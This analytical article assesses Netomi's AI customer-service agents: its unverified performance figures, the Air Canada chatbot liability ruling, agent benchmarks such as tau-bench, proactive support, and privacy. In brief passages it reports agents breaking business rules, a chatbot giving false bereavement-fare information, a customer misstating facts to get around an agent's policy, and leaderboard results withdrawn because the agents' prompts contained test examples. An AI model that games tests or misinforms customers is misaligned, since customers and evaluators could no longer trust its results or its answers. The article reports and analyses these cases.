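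OpenAI acknowledges that the data in such work is "often incomplete, conflicting, or time-sensitive", while Netomi advertises answers with "no gaps, no contradictions".

Suppose the passenger going to Denver has the cheapest fare, which doesn't allow changes. The airline's operations system lists the flight as cancelled, which entitles the passenger to a free rebooking. But the booking system hasn't received the update and still shows the flight as on time.

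Validation doesn't help, because the tool call would have the right format either way. The policy check gives the correct answer if it reads the operations system, but if it reads the booking system, it refuses a passenger who is entitled to a new flight. A fixed rule would repeat that mistake for everyone on board. The intent is clear, so low confidence in the classification won't trigger the fallback either. The software has to fetch both records and detect that they differ.

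OpenAI lists ambiguous data as one of the fallback triggers, so Netomi's software may fall back when records conflict. Neither company has explained how the software detects a conflict or which record takes precedence. The authority matrix could send every such case to an employee, but after a storm that might mean hundreds of passengers at once, when employees are busiest. The airline would do better to decide beforehand which system to trust for each fact, such as the operations system for flight status, and escalate only the remaining conflicts.

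Conflicting rules are easier to handle if the policy sets out the exceptions. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a customer who wants to cancel a flight booked by accident. The airline doesn't accept that reason, and the customer tries to get around the rule by calling it a change of plans. The agent should still reject the reason but check for other grounds, because the policy may allow cancellation for a business-class ticket, a booking made within the past 24 hours or a flight the airline cancelled.

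Customers may also give false information. In one task Reddy and colleagues examined, the customer misstates a time to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. With a check against the database, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1, Netomi's model for tool calls in January, handled all 16 runs correctly. Without the check, no version of the agent got more than one run in 16 right. Trusting the database was right in this task, but it would be wrong for the Denver passenger, who may have a cancellation notice from the airline while the booking system is out of date.

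Blocking a wrong action also doesn't solve the customer's problem. In another task, the agent kept running into the same check and failed all five times. After a few rejected attempts, an agent should escalate.

An employee won't always get a hard case right either. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* leaves out 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the original test because of problems with the grading or the task descriptions. Some of the answer keys included cancelling flights that the written policy forbids cancelling, even though the people who wrote them didn't have passengers waiting.

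The simulated airline in *PROBE* has no loyalty programme, no failed payments and no seats that sell out while the agent is working. Real airlines have all three, so Netomi's own logs would probably be better evidence of how its agents handle hard cases. The company has not published those logs.

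## What the published performance figures measure

Netomi has published several performance figures without the data behind them. Most appeared in its April 2026 funding announcement.

| Claim | Where it applies | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| 98% intent classification accuracy | DraftKings, during major sporting events | Netomi and OpenAI |
| Over 40,000 "concurrent customer requests per second" | DraftKings, during major sporting events | Netomi and OpenAI |
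| Responses in under three seconds | DraftKings, during major sporting events | Netomi and OpenAI |
| Deployment in two weeks | Paramount+, chat and voice | Netomi |
| "zero failures, zero broken guardrails, and zero brand violations" | Netomi's whole record | Netomi |

The DraftKings figures first appeared in OpenAI's case study of 8 January 2026. Netomi calls the case study an "outside-in assessment", but OpenAI describes no test of its own and does not say who measured the figures or how. OpenAI also has reasons to present Netomi well, because it sells models to the company and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman was an early investor in Netomi.

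DraftKings has not confirmed the numbers either. Both publications carry the same quotation from Paul Liberman, DraftKings' president of operations, who praises how the software handles "massive spikes in activity" but gives no figure. *Netomi raises $110 million as Accenture and Adobe bet on AI* notes that the numbers are company-reported and hard to compare with competitors' because the industry has no standard public reporting.

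### Accuracy, containment, resolution and satisfaction

Intent classification accuracy is the share of messages the software assigns to the right type of request. Someone has to decide the right type, usually by labelling a sample of messages by hand. Containment is the share of cases that end without reaching a human employee, and the resolution rate is the share in which the customer's problem was solved. Customer satisfaction scores normally come from a short survey after the conversation, so they cover only the people who answer.

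A single case can do well on one measure and badly on another, as these invented examples from an airline show.

| What happens | Intent | Contained | Resolved | Satisfied when surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent moves the passenger to a suitable flight | Right | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The passenger gives up and books with another airline | Right | Yes | No | No |
| The agent hands a refund request to an employee, who pays it | Right | No | Yes | Yes |
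| The agent promises a refund, which the airline refuses a week later | Right | Yes | No | Yes |
| The agent starts a refund by mistake, is corrected, and rebooks the passenger | Wrong | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |

Containment is the easiest of the four measures to raise without helping anyone, because a company can do it by making its employees harder to reach. Resolution is closest to what customers want but harder to measure. A supplier might count a case as resolved when the customer doesn't write again for three days, even if the customer stopped writing because they had switched to another airline.

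Netomi's announcement gives a figure only for intent accuracy. The lack of a resolution rate is notable because suppliers now routinely claim rates above 70%, according to Dynamic Business' *The complete guide to AI-native customer support platforms in 2026*. Those claims may rest on generous definitions of resolution, but a buyer can at least ask for the definitions.

Several suppliers may also take credit for the same improvement in customer satisfaction. MaestroQA's *DraftKings Improves Business Outcomes through AI-Powered Coaching* reports a 30% increase in customer satisfaction at DraftKings and credits software used to coach support staff. If Netomi published a similar increase there, it would be difficult to tell how much each product had contributed.

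### What 98% accuracy allows

OpenAI gives the 98% classification accuracy only for DraftKings, but its case study also mentions a dental insurer that processes nearly two million requests a year through Netomi. At the same accuracy, the software would misclassify almost 40,000 of the insurer's requests a year. Many of these mistakes would do no harm, because the customer can correct the agent or the agent can ask a question before it acts.

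The average can also hide a much higher error rate on unusual requests. Suppose 90% of the messages during a big game ask when a bet will pay out, and the software recognizes every one of them. It could then get a fifth of the remaining messages wrong and still reach 98%:

0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 80% = 98%

The remaining tenth might include the customers who most need a correct answer, such as someone asking DraftKings to close an account because of a gambling problem. Accuracy by request type would show whether it does, but Netomi has published only the overall figure.

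It is also unclear which messages the 98% figure covers. If it excludes messages that Netomi's software sent to its fallback procedure, and those made up 10% of the total, the software would have classified about 88% of all messages correctly.

Even a perfect classification is only the start of the agent's work. If a rebooking has five steps, each succeeds 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance that all five succeed is

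0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904

or about 90%. With ten steps it falls to about 82%. Errors in practice tend to cluster, because a confusing request can cause trouble at several steps, and clustering leaves more of the other requests free of errors. If the errors at all five steps fell on the same requests, the overall success rate would stay at 98%. So five steps at 98% each give between 90% and 98%, depending on how far the errors overlap. This isn't an estimate for Netomi, which has published no success rate for the later steps.

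An AI agent can get most of a task right without finishing it, for example by rebooking a passenger but not refunding the old flight. Tests show a large gap between partial and full completion. Rox, a sales software company, ran 49 models on 36 sales tasks, according to EconoTimes' *Rox's Revenue Bench Finds Leading AI Models Fully Complete Only About 30%* (2026). Most leading models scored about 85% to 91% on average but fully completed only around 30% of the work.

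### How many requests DraftKings sends

"Concurrent customer requests per second" mixes two quantities. Concurrent requests are those in progress at one moment, while requests per second is the rate at which new ones arrive. Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, connects them:

number in progress = arrival rate × average time each takes

If two people a minute enter a café and each stays ten minutes, there will be 20 people in the café on average. This relationship, known as Little's law, holds for any system in which arrivals and departures balance over time, whatever the pattern of arrivals.

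The figure of 40,000 for DraftKings could be the number of requests that arrive each second or the number in progress at once. If each request takes three seconds, 40,000 arrivals per second would mean 120,000 requests in progress, while 40,000 in progress would mean about 13,300 arrivals per second. The two readings agree only if each request takes exactly one second. Netomi describes its response times as "sub-three-second", so the true figures could lie anywhere between the two cases. To reproduce the test, an engineer would need to know which quantity Netomi measured.

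The response time also needs a definition. It could be an average, or a limit that nearly all replies met. At 40,000 requests a second, if 1% of replies were late, that would be 400 late replies every second. The time might also be measured to the first word of the reply or to the last. Even if every reply is fast, a customer who has to send six messages to recover a missing payout will wait longer than three seconds for a solution.

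A rate of 40,000 requests a second comes to 144 million an hour. DraftKings has 5 million monthly users, according to Aerospike, which supplies one of its databases, so each user would have to send about 29 requests in that hour. Netomi's announcement describes "millions of fans seeking support simultaneously", but even two million would be 40% of DraftKings' monthly users. A spike could be much shorter than an hour, but ten seconds at this rate would still produce 400,000 requests, which is a lot of people asking for help in that time.

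Other published counts from the betting industry suggest what a "request" might be. FanDuel, a DraftKings rival, took up to 70,000 bets a minute during the 2025 Super Bowl, according to ZenML's *AI-powered betting assistant for sports wagering platform*. Kong, whose software routes traffic between FanDuel's computer systems, counted 2 billion requests on Super Bowl Sunday. AWS's *DraftKings Scales Its Financial Ledger with Amazon Aurora for Seamless Sports Betting* (2024) reports a million operations a minute in DraftKings' financial ledger.

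| What is counted | Per second |
|---|---|
| Netomi's figure for DraftKings | over 40,000 |
| Software requests at FanDuel, average over Super Bowl Sunday | about 23,000 |
| Operations in DraftKings' ledger | about 16,700 |
| Bets at FanDuel, at the peak | about 1,170 |
| Requests at Netomi's dental insurer, average over a year | about 0.06 |

Netomi's figure is about 34 times FanDuel's peak rate of bets, and it is hard to believe that people ask for support more often than they bet. The figure is much closer to the counts of software requests, the messages that computers exchange automatically. Opening one screen in an app can trigger dozens of them to fetch odds, balances and results. Most likely, Netomi counts requests of this kind, or the figure covers all of DraftKings' traffic and not just the part that reaches the AI agent. OpenAI's wording allows the second reading, since it mentions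 "traffic during major sporting events" before Netomi's response times.

Keeping software running under that load would still be an achievement, but a buyer would learn little from it about how many customers' questions the agent can answer at once. The 98% accuracy figure would also cover far fewer messages, because an automatic request for a balance has no intent to classify. Netomi hasn't published that smaller number.

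### The two-week launch at Paramount+

Netomi says it deployed its chat and voice software for Paramount+ in two weeks and went live on a Wednesday. That Saturday, 24 January 2026, Paramount+ streamed the mixed martial arts event UFC 324, and on Sunday it carried an American football championship game. Paramount+ became the most popular app in Apple's US App Store that weekend.

UFC confirms Netomi's figure of 5.93 million concurrent streams at the peak. But that figure measures the number of screens showing the fight, and Netomi's software did not deliver the video. If one in every thousand of those streams led to a request for help over four hours, there would have been 5,930 requests, or about one every two and a half seconds. That is a very different load from the one Netomi reports at DraftKings. The actual number could be much higher if many viewers had trouble logging in. Netomi has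 not said how many requests its agents received that weekend or how many they solved.

The two weeks could have begun when the parties signed a contract, or later, when Netomi had access to Paramount's systems and the company's rules were ready to load. Netomi does not list what the agents could do on the first day. A streaming service gets many simple requests, such as resetting a password or cancelling a subscription, so the same schedule would be ambitious for an airline whose agents have to apply fare rules and change bookings.

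Netomi says Paramount has since extended the software to its other brands. That is better evidence, because Paramount would be less likely to do this if the launch had gone badly. Paramount could see its own complaints and costs when it decided, but it has not published them.

### What "zero failures" would have to mean

Netomi describes itself as the only customer experience platform with a "flawless track record". SiliconANGLE attributed the claim to Netomi when it reported on the round. To prove it, Netomi would need its competitors' records as well as its own, and customer service companies don't normally publish their failures.

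A failure could be an outage, a wrong answer, an unauthorized refund or any case where the customer didn't get what they needed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* gives four examples from customer service: incorrect information, a broken policy, an unfinished transaction and a misunderstood intent. If a misunderstood intent counts as a failure, Netomi's figures contradict each other, because 98% intent accuracy means the software misunderstands 2% of requests. "Failure" must therefore mean something narrower in the announcement, perhaps a system outage or an incident serious enough for a client to complain.

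With a definition, a record of no failures can give a limit on the failure rate. If each case fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that still leaves a 5% chance of such a clean record is approximately

*p* = 3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no failures in *n* cases, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence.

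| Cases checked, all without failure | Failure rate is below about | Failures still possible per million cases |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The rule works only if the checked cases are a fair sample and independent of each other. A thousand passengers from the same cancelled flight, all asking for the next one, are closer to one test than to a thousand. Reviewers must also catch the failures. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to 6/*n*.

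Netomi has published neither the number of cases nor the method of checking, so its claim doesn't support any particular failure rate.

The SiliconANGLE and VentureBeat articles mention no complaints or errors at any of Netomi's customers, but they don't describe looking for any. Complaints would be hard to trace to Netomi anyway, because someone who gets a wrong answer in United's app will blame United and may not know that Netomi exists.

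### Liability for a wrong answer

The Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) involved the kind of mistake that a record of zero failures could miss. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounted bereavement fares. The chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought tickets at the normal price and applied. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow claims after the journey.

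Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information the chatbot gave, and that Moffatt could have read the correct policy on a page linked in the chatbot's answer. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, rejected both arguments. It held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, that the company was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers had no reason to trust one part of it less than another. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that Air Canada had carelessly given false information on which a customer reasonably relied. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

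By most of the measures above, the conversation would probably have looked like a success. The chatbot recognized the subject, no employee had to step in, and the customer went on to buy tickets. Only checking the answer against the airline's policy would have revealed the mistake.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, and a company with different facts might win. But it shows that a company can be liable for its chatbot's wrong answer even when the right one is a click away. The sum was small for an airline, but software that gets a policy wrong may repeat the mistake to everyone who asks. If one of Netomi's agents did this, the customer would most likely claim against the airline or insurer, whose contract with Netomi, which is not public, would determine who finally paid.

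### Independent tests of AI agents

Tests that outsiders can repeat avoid some of these problems, because their tasks are public and success is defined in advance. The best known for customer service is τ-bench ("tau-bench"), which Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) developed at Sierra, one of Netomi's competitors. It originally had 115 tasks set in a simulated shop and 50 in a simulated airline.

In τ-bench, as in its successor τ²-bench, a language model plays the customer, who might want to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed for the cheapest version. When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the company's database matches the one correct result and whether the agent gave the customer any required information. The agent must pass both checks, and politeness doesn't count toward the result.

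This method is fast and prevents lenient grading, but it can miss errors. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could return an item without asking the customer to confirm, which breaks the policy, and still pass because the database is correct.

They also introduced a stricter measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on *all* of *k* attempts at the same task. If the agent succeeds *c* times in *n* runs of a task, the estimate for that task is

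pass^k = (number of ways to choose *k* of the *c* successes) ÷ (number of ways to choose *k* of the *n* runs)

and the final score is the average over all tasks. For example, an agent that succeeds in six of eight runs has a 75% success rate. There are 28 ways to pick two of the eight runs, and in 15 of them both runs are successes, so pass^2 is 15/28, or about 54%.

Pass^4, the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task four times in a row, can differ between agents with the same average success rate. One agent might have a 75% chance of success on every task, which gives it a pass^4 of about 32%. Another might always solve three quarters of the tasks and never solve the rest, which gives it a pass^4 of 75%. An airline would much rather have the second agent, because it could find out which requests the agent can't handle and send them straight to employees.

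In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks, but only about 25% of the retail tasks in all eight of eight attempts. Models have improved a lot since then, and Sierra has made the tests harder. τ²-bench, from June 2025, added technical support for a phone company, where the customer also has to take steps such as changing a setting. Sierra's τ³-Bench (2026) added voice calls and a bank with 698 internal documents, and corrected errors in the older tasks.

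| Tasks | Highest score | Model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone company | 99.3% | Claude Opus 4.6 | LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* |
| Shop | 91.9% | Claude Opus 4.6 | AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail* (2026) |
| Bank | 51.3% | Qwen3.8 Max | Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* |

The best score for the airline tasks on OpenRouter's list is 80%, between those for the shop and bank tasks. These lists do not cover every new model, so the true best scores may be higher.

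The bank test is the hardest because the agent has to find the right policy before it can follow it, as it would at most large companies. When Sierra released the test in March 2026, the best model was GPT-5.2, which Netomi was using for planning in January. It solved about 25% of the tasks, and 40% when Sierra gave it only the documents it needed. The best listed model now scores twice as high but still fails almost half of the tasks.

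Voice calls were also difficult at first. With background noise, accents and interruptions, the voice agents Sierra tested in March solved between 26% and 38% of tasks, while the best text models solved about 85%. The voice agents often failed because they misheard a name or email address and couldn't identify the customer. By May, voice agents had closed most of the gap with text models that answer without reasoning first, according to Victor Barres, one of the developers. Netomi's launch at Paramount+ included voice, but its 98% accuracy figure comes from DraftKings. Neither Netomi nor OpenAI has said whether that figure includes any calls.

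Newer tests confirm that models still don't succeed consistently at the same task. In *E-Bench* (2026), which tests changes to records in business software, Kimi-K3 solved 87.6% of tasks at least once in three attempts but only 58.8% all three times. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 83.0% and 57.6%. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran each of its business tasks 20 times. Claude Opus 5, the best model overall, succeeded in 66.5% of the runs.

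An agent could also violate no guardrails and still leave many customers without what they asked for. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) includes 165 tasks designed to test safety. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed the safety checks on 92.1% of them but met every requirement on only 72.7%.

The software company Zapier built AutomationBench to test models on office work in six departments, including customer support. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that every model it tested broke business rules, at least 0.46 times per task on average. By September, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, fully completed 41.6% of the tasks without breaking a rule, according to Artificial Analysis. The models had none of Netomi's additional controls, which would probably have stopped some of the violations.

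Independent tests have their own faults. In December 2025, Princeton removed the results of one type of agent from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard because the agents' instructions contained examples from the test. Public tasks can also end up in a model's training data, which is one reason Artificial Analysis has moved towards tests with secret tasks. Sierra, which sells AI agents, has an interest in which skills its tests reward, although anyone can inspect and run the tasks.

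None of these results includes Netomi's software. Netomi could run its agents on the public airline tasks with and without its controls, using the same language models both times, and publish the difference. Even the 26 airline tasks that Princeton kept after removing the faulty ones would be a start. Attempting each task eight times would take 208 conversations with the controls and 208 without.

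## Support that acts before the customer asks

In all of these tests, the agent starts work when a customer asks for something. Netomi wants its software to start sooner. In proactive support, a company starts helping when it has evidence of a problem, before the customer gets in touch. Info-Tech Research Group, a technology advisory firm, distinguishes reactive service, which begins with a complaint, from proactive service, which begins when software detects that a customer may be heading for a problem.

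### Speed, repairs and advertising

Suppose an online shop's payment page rejects some valid cards. An AI agent that answers the complaints in three seconds is still reactive. To be proactive, the shop would message everyone whose payment failed and suggest another way to pay. If it used those customers' browsing history to offer them another product, that would be advertising. If it repaired the payment page, customers would no longer need the message.

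Fixing the problem itself is usually best when possible. An airline can't change the weather, so contacting passengers early is often the most it can do about a storm. A shop can fix a faulty payment page, but an agent that rescued every failed payment might make the fault seem less urgent, because the shop would lose fewer sales.

Proactive support is hard to separate from advertising, since both can use the same data and even the same message. NiCE's *AI Agents for Proactive Engagement* lists higher revenue among the benefits of a competing product, which decides when to contact a customer, through which channel and with which AI agent. One test is whether the company would send the message even if it could not lead to a sale. An airline's cancellation notice passes, but an offer of lounge access during a long delay probably fails.

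### From signals to an action

Netomi has not published a design for its proactive agents. From its executives' descriptions, an agent would need to go through roughly five steps, shown here for a cancelled flight:

1. Collect signals, such as the flight's status, the booking, the weather and the pages the passenger has opened in the app.
2. Infer the passenger's situation, for example that the cancellation will make them miss a connection.
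3. Choose an action, which might be a message, a seat held on another flight, a changed booking or nothing.
4. Check permission, both from the airline's rules and, for some actions, from the passenger.
5. Carry out the action and confirm that it worked.

A reactive agent gets much of what it needs from the customer. A passenger who writes "need to get to Denver tonight" has given a destination and a deadline, and can approve the new flight. A proactive agent knows the destination from the booking but has to guess the deadline, so getting the customer's permission matters more. Netomi's authority matrix, which sets what an agent may do alone, would be the natural place to require it.

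The second step can involve either detection or prediction. Execs In The Know's *The Future Is Predictive* describes predictive analytics as using past data and machine learning to forecast what customers will do or need. An airline doesn't need to forecast a cancelled flight, because the cancellation is already in its systems. Predicting that a shopper will return a product is much harder.

Mehta compares the whole process to the automated trading systems he used to build. In *Netomi raises $110 million as Accenture and Adobe bet on AI*, he says those systems always combined market prices, news, the firm's existing positions and an assessment of its risk, rather than relying on one signal. For an airline, the equivalents might be flight status, weather, remaining seats and the limits on what the agent may do. Mehta argues that a customer's situation sometimes matters more than what the customer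 writes.

The comparison to trading works for combining many signals quickly, but less well for learning from mistakes. A trading firm can usually see whether a trade made money, and it bears any loss itself. An airline that moves a passenger to the wrong flight may never find out why that person stopped flying with it, and the passenger bears much of the harm.

In Netomi's funding announcement, Mehta calls the goal a "world model for customer experience". In AI research, a world model is a system's internal representation of its surroundings, used to predict what will happen next, including the effects of the system's own actions. Netomi treats the website or app as the world. Its software would track what each visitor does, infer their goal, and change the site before anything goes wrong. A chat would open only when needed, for instance to confirm a complex decision.

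A world model in the researchers' sense would also have to predict what a visitor will do both if the page changes and if it stays the same. Netomi has published no such predictions, so for now the term describes a goal.

### Web pages rearranged for each visitor

WndrCo partner Justin Wexler demonstrated part of this idea to VentureBeat. The software rearranges a product page based on the visitor's browsing, past purchases and apparent intentions. It might show a warning that only some customers need, point out before checkout that two products are incompatible, or suggest ordering a sample when the visitor hesitates. Two people could see quite different pages for the same product without anyone having designed two versions.

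The incompatibility warning is proactive support, since it could save the customer a return. The sample offer is closer to selling. A hesitant shopper may well welcome it, but the software shows it because the shopper might otherwise leave.

Wexler's plan depends on Adobe's website software, Experience Manager. Ten days before Netomi's funding round, Adobe (2026) announced three AI agents for the software that create and update pages, find approved content and enforce a brand's rules. As Adobe describes them, the agents mainly help a company's staff prepare content. Adobe does not mention Netomi or pages that Netomi's software rearranges for each visitor. Adobe's announced integration with Netomi is instead for Brand Concierge, a conversational assistant. That fits poorly with Netomi's announcement, in which the company rejects a "disconnected 'concierge' layer on top" of a website.

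Pages that differ for each visitor would also complicate disputes. The Air Canada case depended on the information Jake Moffatt got from the airline's website. If software composes a page for one person, the company has to keep a copy of it as displayed, or neither side can later show whether it included a warning. Netomi has not said whether its seven-year records would include such copies.

### Four premises and three cases

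Netomi says that customers have always had to describe "problems the system should already have been able to see". Its case for proactive support needs four premises:

1. The company can already see many of its customers' problems.
2. Its software can work out accurately what each customer needs.
3. The company can fix the problem.
4. Customers welcome the intervention.

A cancelled flight fits the first premise because the airline knows about it before most passengers do. United Airlines' *United Adds New Features to Award-Winning Mobile App Like Virtual Gate* (2025) describes tools that automatically offer rebooking options after a delay or cancellation, along with meal and hotel vouchers for eligible passengers. United also texts passengers weather radar maps, with help from generative AI, to explain why a storm elsewhere is delaying their flight. United is a Netomi customer, but its release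 does not mention Netomi.

The second premise is only partly true here. The airline knows that the passenger's flight was cancelled, but not whether the trip is still worth making. Someone who would now miss a wedding may want a refund, which both US and EU rules allow if the passenger declines the alternative. The third premise depends on whether other flights have seats, and after a big storm many don't.

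United avoids some of the guessing by letting passengers decide which flights would suit them. As Puckett (2026) reports in *United Airlines Adds New Standby Features to Mobile App*, passengers whom United has rebooked after a disruption can join the standby list for up to three earlier flights. The airline watches for seats, which it does better than any passenger could, and texts passengers if one opens.

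A billing dispute is harder to anticipate. Suppose a customer's card shows two $40 charges from the same company on the same afternoon. The company can see both, but they could be a mistake or tickets for two people. If the customer disputes a subscription they forgot, the company's records show no error, so software may have nothing to detect after the charge. A reminder before the renewal would help many such customers.

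The third premise has a different problem with bills, because a company can easily refund an overcharge but may not want to. Helping passengers after a cancellation saves an airline phone calls, while looking for overcharges means refunding some customers who would never have asked. The same software could do both jobs, but a company might use it only for problems like cancellations.

The hardest case to foresee is the passenger who wants to sit with a dog in the exit row. Mehta described this case to Dastin and Babu as an example for United's existing chat, but it also shows the limits of proactive support. If the passenger has added a dog to the booking and then picks an exit-row seat, the reservation system can refuse the seat, since airlines generally keep animals out of those rows. If the passenger is only thinking about bringing the dog, the airline has nothing to act on. A note about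 animals on the seat map would help some of these passengers, but the rest would still need to ask.

There is little evidence for the fourth premise. United says that customers who tested its latest app features liked the transparency, the time saved and the live updates, but it gives no figures. These features also mostly provide information, and people may feel differently about software that changes their bookings or rearranges a shop around them.

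### When the software should act

Whether to act depends on how likely the software is to be right and how much a mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the customer has a real problem, *B* the benefit of acting if they do, *H* the harm if they don't, and *c* the cost of acting in either case. Compared with doing nothing, the expected gain is

*p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *H* − *c*

The company should act when this is above zero. Rearranged, the condition is

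*p* > (*H* + *c*) ÷ (*B* + *H*)

Suppose a text message costs $0.50 to send, is worth $12 if it solves a customer's problem, and does $3 of harm if it annoys a customer who has none. The message is worth sending if the chance that the customer has a problem is above 3.5 ÷ 15, or about 23%, so it is worth sending even if three out of four recipients don't need it.

Mistakes cost more when the software moves money or changes a booking. All the values below are invented.

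| Action | Benefit if right | Harm if wrong | Cost of acting | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a text message | $12 | $3 | $0.50 | 23% |
| Refund a $40 charge | $12 | $40 | $0.50 | 78% |
| Change a booking | $60 | $300 | $0.50 | 83% |

If the software estimates a 70% chance that one of the two $40 charges is a duplicate, it should ask the customer before refunding it. A trade with an equal possible gain and loss needs only a better than 50% chance of success to make money on average, before trading costs, so a trading system can be profitable at a level of accuracy far too low for changing people's flights.

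For larger actions, *p* has to be the probability that the action is right for this customer, which can be much lower than the probability that there is a problem. An airline is practically certain that it has cancelled a flight, but if only 60% of the passengers would choose the replacement it has in mind, it should offer that flight and let them decide.

An action that passes the threshold is better than doing nothing, but it may not be the best option. If the software is 85% sure, changing the booking has an expected gain of $5.50, compared with $9.25 for sending a message. With these values and the same probability for both actions, changing the booking is better only above about 86%.

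When a problem is rare, even a message is hard to justify. Suppose 100 of a shop's 10,000 visitors are about to order an incompatible part. The software catches 90 of them but also flags 5% of the other 9,900 visitors, or 495 people. Only 90 of the 585 people it flags, or about 15%, have the problem, which is below the 23% threshold. If the shop cut the false alarm rate from 5% to 2%, the share would rise to 31% and the warning would be worth showing. The shop couldn't decide this from a 98% accuracy figure like the one Netomi publishes for classifying requests, because that figure doesn't show how many of the warnings would be false.

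The result also depends on whether the company counts the annoyance a needless message causes customers. If the company ignored it, *H* would be zero and the threshold would fall to about 4%. By that calculation, the company could send more than 20 unnecessary messages for each useful one and still benefit. In practice, customers would start ignoring the messages, including useful ones such as notice of a cancelled flight.

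### What is in use and what is planned

Proactive contact is already common. Gareiss's *Proactive AI Agents and Assistants* reports a 2024–25 survey of 544 companies, nearly 60% of which contacted customers proactively. Of those, 59% had employees do it, 48% used fixed rules and 47% used AI, with some using more than one method. So a little over a quarter of all the companies used AI for proactive contact. The survey doesn't show how sophisticated the AI was, and a reminder personalized by software could count.

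Netomi once advertised "proactive, predictive and preemptive care" on its website, alongside generative AI. But its product page in March 2026 listed no function for acting before a customer asks, though it did list measures of reactive support, such as containment.

Most descriptions of proactive support from around the time of the funding round are about the future. In April, Reuters paraphrased Mehta as saying that the company "hopes to deploy" agents that solve problems pre-emptively. Netomi writes on its company page that it is "building toward" a world in which businesses act before customers have to call. In *Beyond LLMs*, an undated Netomi article, Mehta wrote that the company had started working toward this and called the full version "ambitious and complex". Accenture used the present tense, describing Netomi's agents as "anticipating needs, taking action", but gave no example.

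On 16 June 2026, less than seven weeks after the round, Netomi announced wider availability on Microsoft's Azure cloud and a closer connection to Dynamics 365, Microsoft's software for managing customer records and sales. Netomi wrote that its architecture "allows enterprises to run customer operations proactively", with AI stepping in "before issues materialize". This wording describes something clients could already do. Netomi may have finished the work since the round, or it may be describing existing software more ambitiously.

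Some features in the June release are proactive only in a weaker sense. One gives human employees suggestions before a case escalates, and the release describes proactive service as solving complex issues "before escalation". Helping an employee see the next difficulty is useful, but a case can't escalate until someone has opened it, so the customer has already had to ask.

The release lists most of the customers from the funding announcement but doesn't link any of them to proactive support. ONUG's *Designing AI-Driven Customer Experience for the Real World*, a summary of a podcast with Mehta, mentions both the shift to proactive engagement and deployments at DraftKings and United, but doesn't state that either company had made that shift. Even the cancelled-flight workflow that OpenAI published in January begins with a customer's query.

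The most unusual deployment is the guide for shoppers in Coach's flagship shop. Mehta told VentureBeat that Coach used it there during the holiday season and was introducing it throughout the chain. This description doesn't make clear whether the software approached shoppers or waited for their questions. Coach's owner, Tapestry (2026), published an account of its AI projects in August that mentions neither Netomi nor a shop guide. It covers a summit for employees' own projects, so the omission is weak evidence against the rollout, but the claim still depends on Mehta's word.

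Searches up to early December 2026 found no later release from Netomi and no named customer using its software to act before people ask, though some may be doing so privately. Netomi says it offers this capability, but the rearranged web pages have been shown publicly only as a demonstration.

### Privacy

Customers who ask for help choose what to reveal, but with proactive support the company draws its own conclusions from data they may not know it is using. Someone reading an insurer's pages about cancer cover might be ill or helping a parent. A betting customer who looks up how to close an account might have a gambling problem. A well-meant message about cancer or gambling could appear on a phone the whole family uses, where relatives could read it.

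The best cases for proactive support need little of this data. An airline can warn passengers about a cancellation using only the booking and the flight's status, which it must hold anyway. The rearranged pages depend much more on browsing data and inferred intentions, and their benefits are less certain. A company could get much of the value by starting with alerts about faults in its own service, without using people's browsing data.

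EU law makes a similar distinction. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. A contract with the customer is one such basis, but only for processing that is necessary to perform the contract. In *Mousse* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that a French rail company did not need to know whether customers were "Mr" or "Ms" to sell them train travel, even if it wanted to personalize its messages. An airline would also find it difficult to argue that it must analyse a passenger's browsing to fly them to Denver. It would probably need the passenger's consent, or a legitimate interest that outweighs the passenger's own. Separate EU rules generally require consent for tracking cookies.

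People in the EU can also object to profiling. The company must then stop profiling them for direct marketing, but it may sometimes continue for other purposes if it has compelling grounds. It therefore matters legally whether a rearranged page counts as support or advertising. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A text message is unlikely to qualify, but an automated refusal of an insurance claim could.

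The United States has no general federal privacy law of this kind. Many states let residents opt out of targeted advertising and some kinds of profiling, though the definitions and exceptions vary by state.

### Concessions based on customer value

In the June release, Netomi says its software can support upgrades, rebooking or concessions "based on inventory, pricing, and customer value". A concession could be a voucher or a waived fee. Netomi doesn't define customer value, but the term normally means the profit a company expects from a customer over time.

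There is a reasonable case for tailoring. After a cancellation, an airline may have five free seats and 150 passengers who want them, so it needs a way to choose. Airlines already give priority to frequent flyers, who know about it and can see how to qualify. An airline can also tailor by need, for example by giving the first seat to someone who would otherwise miss the last connection of the day.

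The objection is that customer value is hidden and has little to do with how much trouble the company has caused. Two passengers stuck at the airport overnight have lost the same amount of time, whatever their value to the airline. A prediction of future profit may also correlate with income, age or neighbourhood, and through them with race, even if the software uses none of these directly. Proactive support makes differences in treatment harder to notice. A customer who complains can ask for what another passenger received, but one who never gets an offer may not know there was one.

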